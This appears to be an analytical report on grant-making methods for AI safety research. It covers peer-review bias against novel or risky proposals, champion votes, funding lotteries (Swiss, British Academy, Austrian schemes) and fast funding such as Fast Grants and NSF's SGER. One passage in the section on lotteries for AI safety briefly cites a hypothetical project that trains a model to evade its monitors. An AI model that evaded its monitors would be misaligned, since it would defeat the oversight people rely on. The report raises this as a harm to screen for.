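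A funder's stated preference for novelty does not seem to be enough to change what its panels do. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to back "high risk/high gain" research, and told its panels not to avoid risk. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined the ERC's first seven years, when it funded about a tenth of some 43,000 applications. Applicants who had published highly novel work were less likely to win funding, even among those with a paper in the most cited 1% of their field. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers. The 2025 version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions. The study measures the novelty of applicants' past work rather than their proposals, so it counts someone with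 a novel record and a cautious plan as novel. Workload may have been part of the problem. According to the news outlet Science|Business, the 2025 version describes panels so overwhelmed with proposals that they took shortcuts.

Rejection may also change what researchers do next. Early-career applicants who reached the ERC's second stage and failed went on to do less novel work, and Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a lesson learned from the rejection. A funder that checked only how it treated the novel proposals it received would miss the ones researchers never submitted.

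The NIH evidence complicates this picture because it separates novelty from risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Marshall and Warren, who proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was simple to test, and Marshall did so partly by swallowing the bacteria. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined which grants the NIH renewed across 103,164 rounds of funding from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, all based on papers the grants had already produced.

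| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | How much less often NIH renewed the riskiest tenth than the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the most and least cited paper | 9.5 percentage points |
| Later researchers cite a paper but not the work it built on | 11.1 |
| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 |
| Topics that no other grantee in the area was studying | 4.0 |

Novelty, measured separately, was associated with a higher renewal rate. This may be consistent with the medical school experiment, where only extremely novel proposals did badly. Investigators also have results by the time of a renewal, so an idea that first seemed strange may no longer worry the committee. The result in the first row of the table may also have a simple explanation. A grant with a wide gap has at least one poorly cited paper, and a committee may have turned it down because some of the work was poor.

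There is fairly good evidence that panels penalise risk, and mixed evidence that they penalise novelty itself. Gallo and Schmaling found that a proposal's risks influence scores more than its strengths do, which is consistent with this. Novelty is also harder to define in AI safety. A keyword measure compares a proposal with an established literature, and a method unheard of in one school of thought may be routine in another.

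### Whether the lower score is deserved

A low score for a risky proposal is justified if such proposals usually fail. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas far outside what they know, but they concede that highly novel work might have worse prospects on average. Applicants can also be overconfident about their own ideas, in which case a sceptical panel benefits the public.

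Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a funder should be most tolerant of risk where it knows least, for instance with a new investigator or in a new research area, because it can learn the most from a trial there. They find the reverse in the NIH data, where the penalty for risk was sharper for new investigators and tended to be sharper for more novel research. If their argument is right, this matters more in AI safety than in biomedicine, because a young field has many applicants with short records.

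They also found that, among the grants NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. This would be expected if risky grants had to meet a higher standard for renewal. But the comparison averages over all the renewed grants, while a funder needs to know how the risky grants that just missed renewal would have done if renewed, which nobody observed. Risky projects might also produce patentable work more often for reasons unrelated to the renewal standard.

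It is plausible, but not proved, that panels mark down risky work more than it deserves. Public funders also have a non-scientific reason for caution, since they answer to politicians who may prefer a steady record of modest successes to one major success among many failures.

### The upper-tail argument

The case for backing long shots depends on the few projects in a portfolio that produce by far the largest results. Research output is lopsided. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant received 116 citations and the average grant 291, because a small number of grants received thousands.

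A scoring form can undervalue a long shot even if every reviewer judges it correctly. Suppose two projects cost the same. The safe one has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 units, so its expected value is 9. The long shot has a 10% chance of a result worth 200, so its expected value is 20. If reviewers rate importance and feasibility from 1 to 10 and the funder averages the two, the long shot can still score lower.

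| | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Importance score | Feasibility score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 90% | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Long shot | 10% | 200 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The safe project wins with less than half the long shot's expected value because the importance scale has a maximum, so a result twenty times as valuable earns only twice the points. Averaging would rank the projects correctly if one extra point meant the same multiple on both scales, such as a doubling of the value or of the chance of success. With doubling, the long shot would lead by 4.3 points on importance and trail by 3.2 on feasibility. Reviewers do not use rating scales this way, and few forms include instructions to do so.

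A funder needs many long shots to be likely to gain from them. Ten such projects have a total expected value of 200, against 90 for ten safe ones, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. With forty, that chance falls to about 1.5%. These probabilities assume that the projects fail independently. Forty AI safety projects that all assumed a model's aims can be read from its internal computations would fail together if the assumption were false, so funding them would be close to making a single bet. The funder would do better to spread its long shots across rival schools of thought.

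The argument is strongest where only the best result matters, as when several teams are looking for a method that everyone could use once one team found it. The best of ten safe projects is still worth about 10, while the best of the ten long shots has an expected value of 130. The argument hardly applies to work such as maintaining a set of safety tests, where most of the value comes from reliability and no exceptionally valuable result is possible.

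The best evidence on whether panels overlook exceptional projects favours the panels, and nothing above proves otherwise. In Li and Agha's data, a score one standard deviation worse predicted 15% fewer citations overall and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants. A grant near the 0th percentile produced about 0.05 more of these top papers than one at the tenth, which doubled the average number per grant because such papers are very rare. Reviewers seem to recognise many of the exceptional projects they fund, but data on funded grants cannot show whether they also reject many.

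Earlier work using the ERC study's measure of novelty found that highly novel papers vary more in their citations and more often become highly cited, but that recognition comes late and mostly from other fields. A panel of specialists judging applicants by their recent citations would therefore be poorly placed to recognize the value of such work, and so would an evaluator who stopped counting citations after two years.

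### Champion votes

Averaging can also deny funding to a proposal that one reviewer thinks is outstanding. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 10, 5, 5 and 4, and another 7, 7, 7 and 6. The averages are 6.0 and 6.75, so if the funding line is 6.5, only the second is funded.

Whether this is an error depends on why the reviewer gave a 10. If reviewers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average already captures all the information the scores contain about a proposal's quality, and a lone 10 is most likely luck. The champion has a reasonable argument if the other three reviewers gave middling scores because they did not follow the idea, while the fourth understood it. In AI safety, the fourth reviewer might also belong to the applicant's school of thought and give a 10 to anything from it.

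Discussion tends to work against a reviewer who champions a proposal. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment suggesting that evaluators lower their scores more after seeing colleagues' criticism than they raise them after seeing praise. Working scientists may not want funders to rely on the average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (*Choose Your Moments*, 2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores, and found that, unlike the agencies, the researchers did not simply follow the average.

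A champion vote, or "golden ticket", lets one reviewer overrule the rest. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program one vote that guarantees funding for one proposal. NSF proposes trials of the same idea in its 2027 budget request. In one Swiss call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals could have been candidates for such a vote, because at least one reviewer had voted above the funding boundary. But the published study of the Villum votes consists of interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk, and does not compare the results of the chosen projects with those of any alternative.

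Wang tried to fill this gap by using the rejected ICLR papers to test whether a conference with room for a few more papers should take those with the best average scores or those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Wang identified the second group by ranking papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. If the conference had room for 10% more papers, those with the best averages would beat those with an enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points of citations. The papers with an enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random. Wang also matched 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Their later citations differed by a negligible 0.17 points.

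This seriously weakens the simplest case for golden tickets, which is that averaging discards the information in one reviewer's high score. But a reviewer with a single ticket has to choose which proposal deserves it, and may draw on reasons that never appeared in the scores. Wang also compared average citation percentiles, which rank a paper that transforms its field barely higher than one that is merely in the top 1%. As Wang acknowledges, the result therefore provides little evidence about the most exceptional projects, which golden tickets are meant to fund.

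Another proposal is to look for disagreement of any kind, on the theory that risky, high-return projects divide reviewers. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 funded biomedical applications. Neither the standard deviation nor the range of the reviewers' scores was associated with later citations. But the 227 came from 2,063 submissions, and a proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would usually have missed the funding line, so the sample left out most of the applications that could have tested the theory best.

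The ICLR data include such cases, and the results are mixed. Papers that Wang selected for high variance in their scores did 3 percentile points better than papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, but 4.7 points worse than papers with the highest average scores. They did not clearly do better than a random selection. The theory's premise that reviewers disagree more about novel work is also doubtful. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others, and Wang cites a study of 49 journals with the same result. A funder that used disagreement to find novel proposals would probably select many that were badly explained rather than novel.

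### Scoring risk separately

The remaining remedy is to change what reviewers score, or to give risky work its own budget. Reviewers could rate a project's value if it succeeds separately from its chance of success, so that a low chance would no longer lower the whole score. But Wang cites research showing that panels weigh separate criteria unevenly when they merge them into one judgement, so reviewers who dislike risk could still penalize risky projects when combining the two ratings. The funder would therefore have to set the formula for combining them in advance.

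There is not much evidence that remedies for reviewers' penalty on novel or risky proposals work. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about their blind spots and giving them a numerical measure of each proposal's novelty, but their experiment tested neither. In a 2023 paper for the think tank Brookings, Azoulay set out four ideas for randomised trials at NIH to test ways of reducing or even reversing the penalty on risk.

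Separate budgets have a longer record, and it is not encouraging. In 2021, NIH made 106 special awards for high-risk research, equal to 1.4% of the number of its standard project awards. NSF once ran a program that let its own officers fund risky exploratory work without outside review. Veugelers and colleagues report that several of the projects had transformative results, but that the officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available. Since the program did not use outside reviewers, they could not have caused the officers' caution.

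## Lotteries among proposals judged fundable

Reviewers can usually tell weak proposals from strong ones, but they often disagree about which of the strong ones are best, so some funders choose among those by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which began using lotteries in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019, and funders in Austria, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom now use them for some of their grants.

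Funding lotteries differ greatly in how much they leave to chance. In a full lottery, every application that meets the formal requirements enters the draw. In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject proposals they judge not good enough, and the funder draws among the rest. In a tie-break lottery, the funder ranks proposals as usual, funds the best, and draws only among those too close to the funding line to separate. The table shows how each might work in a call with 100 applications and money for 15 grants.

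| Type | Proposals in the draw | Grants awarded without a draw | Chance of winning for a proposal in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lottery | 100 | 0 | 15% |
| Partial lottery, 60 pass | 60 | 0 | 25% |
| Tie-break at the line | 8 | 11 | 50% |

A funder can also hold the lottery before peer review, so that reviewers don't have to read most of the applications. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links this order to greater representation of women and a lower estimated cost in one German funding line.

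A simple partial lottery can reject a proposal that every reviewer thought outstanding and fund one that barely passed. Goldberg and colleagues argue that neither applicants nor the funder would accept this. Using a lottery only to break ties avoids most of these cases, but the funder then needs a rule for deciding which proposals are too close to separate.

### How the Swiss foundation decides who enters the draw

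Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe such a rule. Several of them worked for the foundation. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6, and a statistical model treats each score as the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the panel member + error

The procedure then has four steps.

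1. The model estimates each proposal's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. A low score from a habitually strict member counts for less against a proposal than the same score from a generous one.
2. The foundation computes each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good. A proposal with two rivals, whose probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, has an expected rank of 1.9.
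3. It places a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
4. Around each expected rank it marks a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true rank. It funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and draws among those whose interval includes the line.

Heyard and colleagues applied this method to 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in 2020, with enough money to fund 32. The humanities, social sciences and biology panels needed no draw. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel each had four proposals too close to the funding line to separate, and could fund two of them. A draw would therefore have decided four of the 32 fellowships.

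The foundation deliberately kept the draw small by using a 50% interval, which Heyard and colleagues call "a political choice" made because lotteries are controversial. The more conventional 95% interval would have put more proposals into the draw. A funder can use statistics to estimate how uncertain a ranking is, but still has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a draw.

The ranking method is also useful without the draw. In simulations where the true order of proposals was known, its ranks had an average squared error of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for ranking by average score.

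### Setting the odds when the scores are doubtful

Goldberg and colleagues showed that uncertainty alone, the usual justification for the Swiss draw, is not a reason to randomise. They proved that a funder that fully trusts its statistical model can always get the best expected result without drawing lots. A draw is a mixture of possible selections, and the average result of several selections cannot be better than the result of the best one.

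Their alternative, called MERIT, assumes that the funder cannot put trustworthy probabilities on quality and knows only a range for each proposal, for instance from its lowest score to its highest. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. MERIT sets each proposal's probability of selection to maximise the number of truly best proposals the funder can expect to pick in the worst case. The worst case is the true ranking, among those consistent with the ranges, that is least favourable to those probabilities. With two overlapping proposals and one grant, a coin toss guarantees an even chance of funding the better one, while picking either outright could mean certainly funding the worse one. MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose whole range lies above it.

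This would change the outcome for proposals that divide reviewers. In the earlier example, a proposal with scores of 10, 5, 5 and 4 lost to one with 7, 7, 7 and 6 because its average was lower. Their ranges overlap, so MERIT would give each an even chance.

Under this method, a bigger budget can lower an applicant's chance of funding. In one example, two proposals each have a one-in-two chance at a single grant. If the budget grows to two grants, one of them is certain to be among the best two and wins outright, while the other competes with two further proposals for the second grant, and its chance falls to one in three. A public funder might have trouble explaining this to the applicant. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no rule can both give the best worst-case result and guarantee that a bigger budget never lowers an applicant's chance.

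A proposal's chance of selection in a lottery can also depend heavily on a single review score. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing lottery designs on data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation. Changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, because it moved the proposal into or out of the draw. In such cases the funder still relies on an arbitrary cutoff, but uses it to decide which proposals are in the draw instead of which are funded.

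They propose odds that rise steadily with the score:

chance of funding = *w* × score + *b*, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1

The funder chooses *w*, which sets how much a difference in scores affects the chances of funding, and then adjusts *b* until the chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants, *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, proposals scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. This rule is easier to explain than MERIT, but it assumes that scores mean roughly the same thing to different reviewers. MERIT suits a funder that doubts this, because it uses only the order of the ranges.

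### Three premises and their weak points

NIH scores predicted citations slightly, even among good proposals, so a draw discards some information. One of the three claims usually combined in the case for a draw, that scores near the funding line do not distinguish better proposals from worse ones, is therefore too strong. If proposals are spread evenly over a ten-point band and the funder can afford half of them, funding the better-scored half instead of a random half improves the average score by 2.5 percentile points. At the rate in the NIH data, that is about 24 more citations per grant, or 8% of the average grant's citations. A draw over a twenty-point band would lose twice as much. A draw therefore loses little if it is limited to a narrow band, but may lose substantially more if it includes every proposal above a low threshold.

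Advocates also say that ranking proposals finely wastes effort. The UK Metascience Unit, quoted in a 2026 paper by Goldberg and colleagues, reports that panellists spend less time separating similar applications when they can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance. This saves time at the end of a panel meeting, but applicants still write proposals and reviewers still read them, so most of the work remains unless the draw also changes what applicants do.

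The third claim, that a random draw is unbiased, is true, but reviewers decide which proposals enter the draw. If they wrongly exclude half of the unconventional proposals, an impartial draw among the rest will not correct that error.

### What applicants spend on competing

The largest potential saving is in applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which staff at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals. They used an economic model of contests to estimate the resulting loss to science.

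In the model, each scientist has an idea of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time away from research, though a good idea makes a strong proposal easier to write. The scientist chooses the strength *x* that maximises

(*v*<sub>0</sub> + *v*) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

where *η* is the chance of funding, *c* is the value of the research given up, *k* is the share of that cost recovered because writing sharpens the idea, and *v*<sub>0</sub> is any private reward, such as a promotion.

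If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, everyone whose idea is good enough to win writes a proposal just strong enough to keep out the people below them. For the winner with the weakest idea, this effort uses up the whole value of the grant. As awards become scarcer, the weakest winning idea gets better, so keeping rivals out takes more effort. With a single award among very many applicants, the applicants together give up as much science to write proposals as the award funds.

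A lottery breaks this link. If 45% of applicants qualify and a third of those win, qualifying is worth only a third as much as a certain grant, so applicants put a third as much effort into it. The table applies the model assuming perfect reviewers, no private reward, and Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rare.

| Per funded project | Scientific value | Research lost to writing proposals | Net gain |
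|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 45% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition, 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw, 45% qualify and 15% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

A lottery funds weaker projects on average but wastes less effort on choosing them. A private reward of 0.25 makes competition look even worse, because applicants then work harder for something that doesn't benefit science. When 15% of applicants win, the net gain falls to about −0.04.

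These results depend heavily on the assumption that the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst, which is doubtful for research. Suppose instead that one idea in four is worth more than twice the minimum and one in a hundred is worth more than ten times the minimum. The same equations give a net gain of 2.0 per project when 45% win and 3.4 when 15% win, so the tougher competition is better and the draw gives up about 40% of the gain. Assuming perfect reviewers exaggerates this advantage too, since real reviewers miss some of the best ideas. Still, anyone who believes that a few exceptional projects produce most of the value of research, and that panels can recognise some of them, has good reason to oppose a wide draw.

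There is also little evidence so far that applicants spend less time on applications when funding is awarded by lottery. Gross and Bergstrom point out that when an Australian funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it, which suggests that effort depends more on the prize than on the length of the form. But in a survey of applicants to New Zealand's lottery, 75% said that the draw had not changed the time they spent. The model describes long-running competitions whose applicants have learned the odds, so applicants may take years to adjust.

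### More applicants at the British Academy

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery since 2022 to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000. Fellows of the Academy check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from the roughly 60% that pass.

The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicants rose by about 70%. The latest round drew over 1,100, compared with roughly 600 before the trial. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …* (2025), Thomas, Barnett and Emond, who works for the Academy, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowship programs that had kept ordinary review, to check whether demand had grown across the Academy's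 funding. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch.

The mix of applicants changed as well.

| Group | Share before the draw | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British, applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British, awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British, applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British, awards | 2% | 3% |

Awards to these groups rose because more of their members applied. The gap between their share of applications and their share of awards stayed at about two percentage points for Asian applicants and one for Black applicants. A fair draw could create such a gap only by chance, so most of it probably arises at the threshold. These data illustrate the weakness in the third premise. By contrast, applications from researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London did not increase, but their share of awards (counted together with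 independent scholars) rose from 85% to 87%.

With 70% more applicants and the same number of grants, each applicant's chance would fall by about 40%, and the Fellows would have 70% more applications to check. The Academy hoped the draw would reduce the burden on assessors, and the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says it has. If so, each check must have become much quicker. The Academy does not yet know whether the winners' research is better or worse, because grants can last two years and the trial's first phase lasted only three. It has extended the trial to 2028.

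### What the draw did in 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a draw for a different purpose, to help select research that is too speculative for its normal grants. Its 1000 Ideas program awards up to about €175,000 over two years, and by 2025 it had made 107 awards from 1,135 applications. Two members of FWF's board score each anonymous proposal, and an international jury then assesses the most promising ones. The jury chooses some for immediate funding and puts others it considers worthy of funding in a pool. Using sealed letters, FWF then draws about as many winners from the pool as the jury chose outright. FWF does not tell winners whether they were chosen by the jury or by the draw.

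*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which FWF commissioned, compared applicants' publications before and after the funding decision. The comparison groups were the program's rejected applicants and winners of FWF's ordinary Principal Investigator grants, which are usually larger, last four years and go through conventional review.

After their awards, winners combined scientific fields in more unusual ways than rejected applicants did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their average citations did not clearly rise. Because this result covers the whole program, it could come from the money, the freedom to fail or the choice of projects, and it does not isolate the effect of the draw.

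The evaluators credit the draw with weakening the link between past citations and success, but anonymous review is a more plausible reason. Outside the draw, where reviewers could not see who the applicants were, a better citation record changed the chance of success by just 0.2 points. Among proposals in the draw, a citation record one standard deviation better went with a 16-point lower chance of winning, and a more interdisciplinary record went with a 10-point higher one. A fair draw cannot favour either kind of applicant, so these patterns are most likely luck in a small pool, and the evaluators advise treating them as indicative only.

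Citations varied more among researchers funded by 1000 Ideas than among those funded by the ordinary program, with standard deviations of 3.01 and 2.45 after adjustment for expected trends. The figures for rejected applicants were almost as far apart, at 2.97 and 2.52, but that difference was not statistically significant. Vingre and colleagues therefore attribute the wider spread among funded researchers to how the program funds research. Because the two gaps are so similar, much of the extra spread may instead reflect the kind of researcher who applies to a program that advertises risk.

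Many of the projects turned out to be risky. In *Funding high-risk research*, an article about the evaluation, Vingre writes that around a quarter of awardees missed their original objectives. According to the evaluation itself, 21% of 56 awardees had experienced a failure, such as data that did not support their main hypothesis, while 45% had projects still under way. Excluding the unfinished projects, the share is nearly 40%. Most awardees with an opinion said their project had produced useful insights even where the first idea failed, though they had an interest in saying so.

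The draw does not seem to explain why the program funded risky ideas. In the survey, 57% of applicants whom the jury chose outright strongly agreed that their idea had a significant chance of failing, compared with 46% of those who went into the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a jury told to look for bold ideas can find them without a draw. A cleaner test of the draw would compare the later results of the jury's choices with those of the drawn winners, because both groups had the same anonymity, grant size and duration.

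### Whether applicants accept a draw

Applicants have accepted lotteries better than one might expect, given that a public funder has to justify its choices and a draw may seem to give applicants no reason. In the Austrian survey, 81% of awardees and 57% of unfunded applicants thought a draw acceptable for 1000 Ideas. Support for anonymity was higher, at 97% and 85%. About half of each group associated the draw with a greater risk of funding poor research, and some objected that it was an irresponsible way to spend public money. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive saw greater acceptance among rejected applicants as an unexpected benefit.

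Much of this acceptance may depend on the grants being small. Most Austrian respondents were more doubtful about using draws elsewhere, and FWF says the method has limits for large, long-term programs. It has promised to set the criteria for using a draw before each call and to report on them afterwards. Without criteria set in advance, a funder could look at the ranking and then decide on a draw to give a favoured proposal a second chance.

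FWF's practice of not telling winners how they won is harder to defend. It protects them from the suspicion that they were merely lucky, which matters because about a fifth of awardees thought a draw lowered the prestige of a grant. But secrecy also gives up a possible benefit. Gross and Bergstrom hope that visible randomness would stop universities from treating grants as a measure of merit, and so reduce the private rewards that drive wasted effort.

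### Would a draw work for AI safety?

A lottery funds a random sample of the proposals that pass the threshold, so the funder has to rely on the threshold, instead of a ranking, to screen for quality. Setting that threshold is harder in AI safety than in most fields because reviewers may disagree about what makes a proposal fundable at all. If most of a panel comes from one school of thought, that school's proposals will tend to get higher average scores than a rival school's. A threshold between those averages would fill the lottery with the majority school's proposals, and the lottery would look neutral even though the choice of panel had determined which school got funded.

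One remedy is to admit to the lottery any proposal that a competent minority of reviewers judges fundable. Among rejected machine learning papers, those with one enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers drawn at random, so this more generous threshold would probably lower the average quality of the pool. That seems acceptable for small exploratory grants, where one school of thought would otherwise define the field, but much less so for a multi-year grant to a large team.

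A lottery in a small program could also exclude a whole research approach by chance. If the program draws four grants from twenty proposals, and five take a particular approach, there is a 28% chance that the approach gets nothing. Separate draws for each research area would prevent this, much as the Swiss foundation already ranks and draws within each panel.

Possible harm is the strongest reason for caution. Some safety research could help attackers or create the danger it studies. For instance, a project might train a model to evade its monitors in order to learn how to catch it. If three reviewers gave such a proposal a 9 and a fourth, who noticed the danger, gave it a 1, its average of 7 would pass a threshold of 6. Using the lowest and highest scores as the range in MERIT would not help, because a range from 1 to 9 overlaps nearly every other proposal's range, and the warning would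 count as ordinary uncertainty about quality. A funder should check for harm separately, before the draw, and reject any proposal that draws a well-founded objection, whatever its scores.

That check would be difficult to combine with Austrian-style anonymity, since the funder needs to know whether a team can handle dangerous material safely. In a field this small, reviewers would also be able to identify some applicants. One Austrian reviewer, who knew of only seven other people able to do similar work, tried to guess who two applicants were and got one right.

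A draw also does little to reduce delay. 1000 Ideas takes about five months from the close of a call to the announcement, even with short proposals and no ranking within the pool. Most of that time is spent checking and reading proposals and convening people, which a partial lottery still requires.

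## Fast decisions: Fast Grants and its public counterparts

To decide within days or weeks, a funder has to drop something that slows ordinary review, such as long proposals, outside panels or repeated checks by administrators. Private donors did this on a large scale in 2020, and NSF has let its own staff do it on a smaller scale since 1990.

### Six thousand applications and twenty reviewers

Fast Grants paid for research on COVID-19. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu founded it in April 2020, after learning that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants to the new virus. They ran it from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and launched about ten days after having the idea. In the online magazine Future (2021), the founders write that they planned for an application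 form that took under 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours, and money a few days later. According to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, they worked through the first batch over the Easter weekend.

Fast Grants offered $10,000 to $500,000 per grant, according to its page *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. Applicants had to run an academic research group, be already working on a project that could help within six months, and need more money to finish it. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week. During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. They received more than 6,000 applications in all and funded about 4% of them. George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021) reports nearly $7 million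 in later donations.

Twenty scientists, most early in their careers, reviewed the applications. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but they did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, which is close to a champion vote. Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That makes 400 to 800 hours for 6,000 applications, or four to eight minutes per application, combined across all its reviewers.

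The founders admit that they looked for promising projects quickly and did not try to optimise for fairness. They doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. They could have tested this by asking a second group to spend longer on a sample of the same applications, but they do not report doing so. Infectious disease specialists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies, according to press reports summarised by InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles non-profit organisations. InfluenceWatch also relays a complaint that reviewers favoured prominent affiliations. A large fraction of the grants did go to scientists at the top twenty universities, although reviewers did not formally score the institution.

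Fast Grants made more than 130 awards while deciding within 48 hours, then allowed itself 14 days for a second call in July 2020, because the obvious projects were under way and the rest needed closer analysis. Two days was enough when good projects were easy to recognise, which is seldom the case in AI safety.

A short form also takes applicants less effort today than it did in 2020, because a language model can fill in a 30-minute form in seconds. The founders of Fast Grants saw almost no spam at the time. Fast Grants also had a simple filter, since only heads of academic groups could apply. An AI safety funder that wants independent researchers and small non-profits to apply would have to drop that filter.

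### What the grantees said

In a survey of grant recipients, 32% said the money sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Advocates of fast funding often quote the second figure, which is a direct estimate of additionality.

Grantees' claims that their work would not have happened without the grant are weak evidence, as grantees' own accounts usually are. The claims are also hard to reconcile with the eligibility rule, which required every applicant to be working on the project already, though some grantees may have meant that a later stage would not have happened. The founders themselves think it quite possible that most grantees would have found the money eventually. Their best judgement is that the program sped up some quite important work by perhaps six months.

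The survey had no comparison group, although thousands of rejected applicants could have served as one. If most of the scientists who narrowly missed a grant did their proposed work anyway within a few months, the true additionality was far below 64%. The respondents were also heads of laboratories in an emergency, when many of them had little other funding for the new topic. A graduate student who wants to start in AI safety might depend on a grant more or less than they did.

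Some of the projects clearly mattered. A Yale team showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, and the sequencing laboratories that Fast Grants supported helped raise US tracking of new variants about sixfold around the start of 2021. But the founders acknowledge that the program did not change the timetable for vaccines. It also paid for drug trials, most of which never started because university ethics boards took as long as usual to approve them. An AI safety project can stall similarly if the money arrives within a week but access to computing power or to a company's models takes three months.

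### Grants on one officer's judgement

NSF ran its Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) from 1990 to 2006. A researcher usually discussed the idea with a program officer, then sent a proposal of a few pages, and the officer decided without outside reviewers. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013), which NSF commissioned, counts 4,972 grants worth $284 million, an average of less than $60,000 each. In 2005 NSF funded 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times its rate for proposals that went to reviewers. Officers had already done most of the selecting in conversation before researchers submitted proposals. Selecting this way saves time, but an auditor cannot see which researchers the officers discouraged.

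Wagner and Alexander conclude that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results, and at one point describe these as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry". David Lang, who runs a non-profit that makes small science grants, repeats the figure in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (2024) and adds that the evaluators defined "transformative" rigorously.

The evaluation does not support Lang's claim. Wagner and Alexander started from NSF's guidelines for the program, which mention untested ideas, emerging areas and new approaches to established topics, but they concede that the guidelines do not define transformation. For their case studies, they picked projects that grantees or program officers, who both had an interest in the answer, had described as transformative. They then looked for support in citations and other documents. They had expected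 about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones, but their conclusion combines the two categories. NSF also did not ask for transformative research during most of the program's life. According to *The Promise and Perils of Transformative Research*, the word entered the SGER criteria only after 2004.

They also had no control group, which they considered impossible for high-risk research. They compared their 10% with 3% from a National Academies report, but the 3% was an expectation, not a rate measured by the same loose standard. The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentage. In one, an officer backed a plan to read DNA by threading it through a tiny pore, before anyone had proposed this in a refereed journal, and the work helped to found a new approach to sequencing. Small grants can clearly start something large, but it remains unknown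 how often they do, or whether a panel would have refused the same projects.

Some evidence suggests that SGER grants led to further NSF-funded research. Two-thirds of the grantees who answered the survey had based a regular NSF proposal on their results or planned to, and 73% of those known to have submitted one had won an award. Part of that success must reflect whom the officers chose to fund.

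### Why officers left the money unspent

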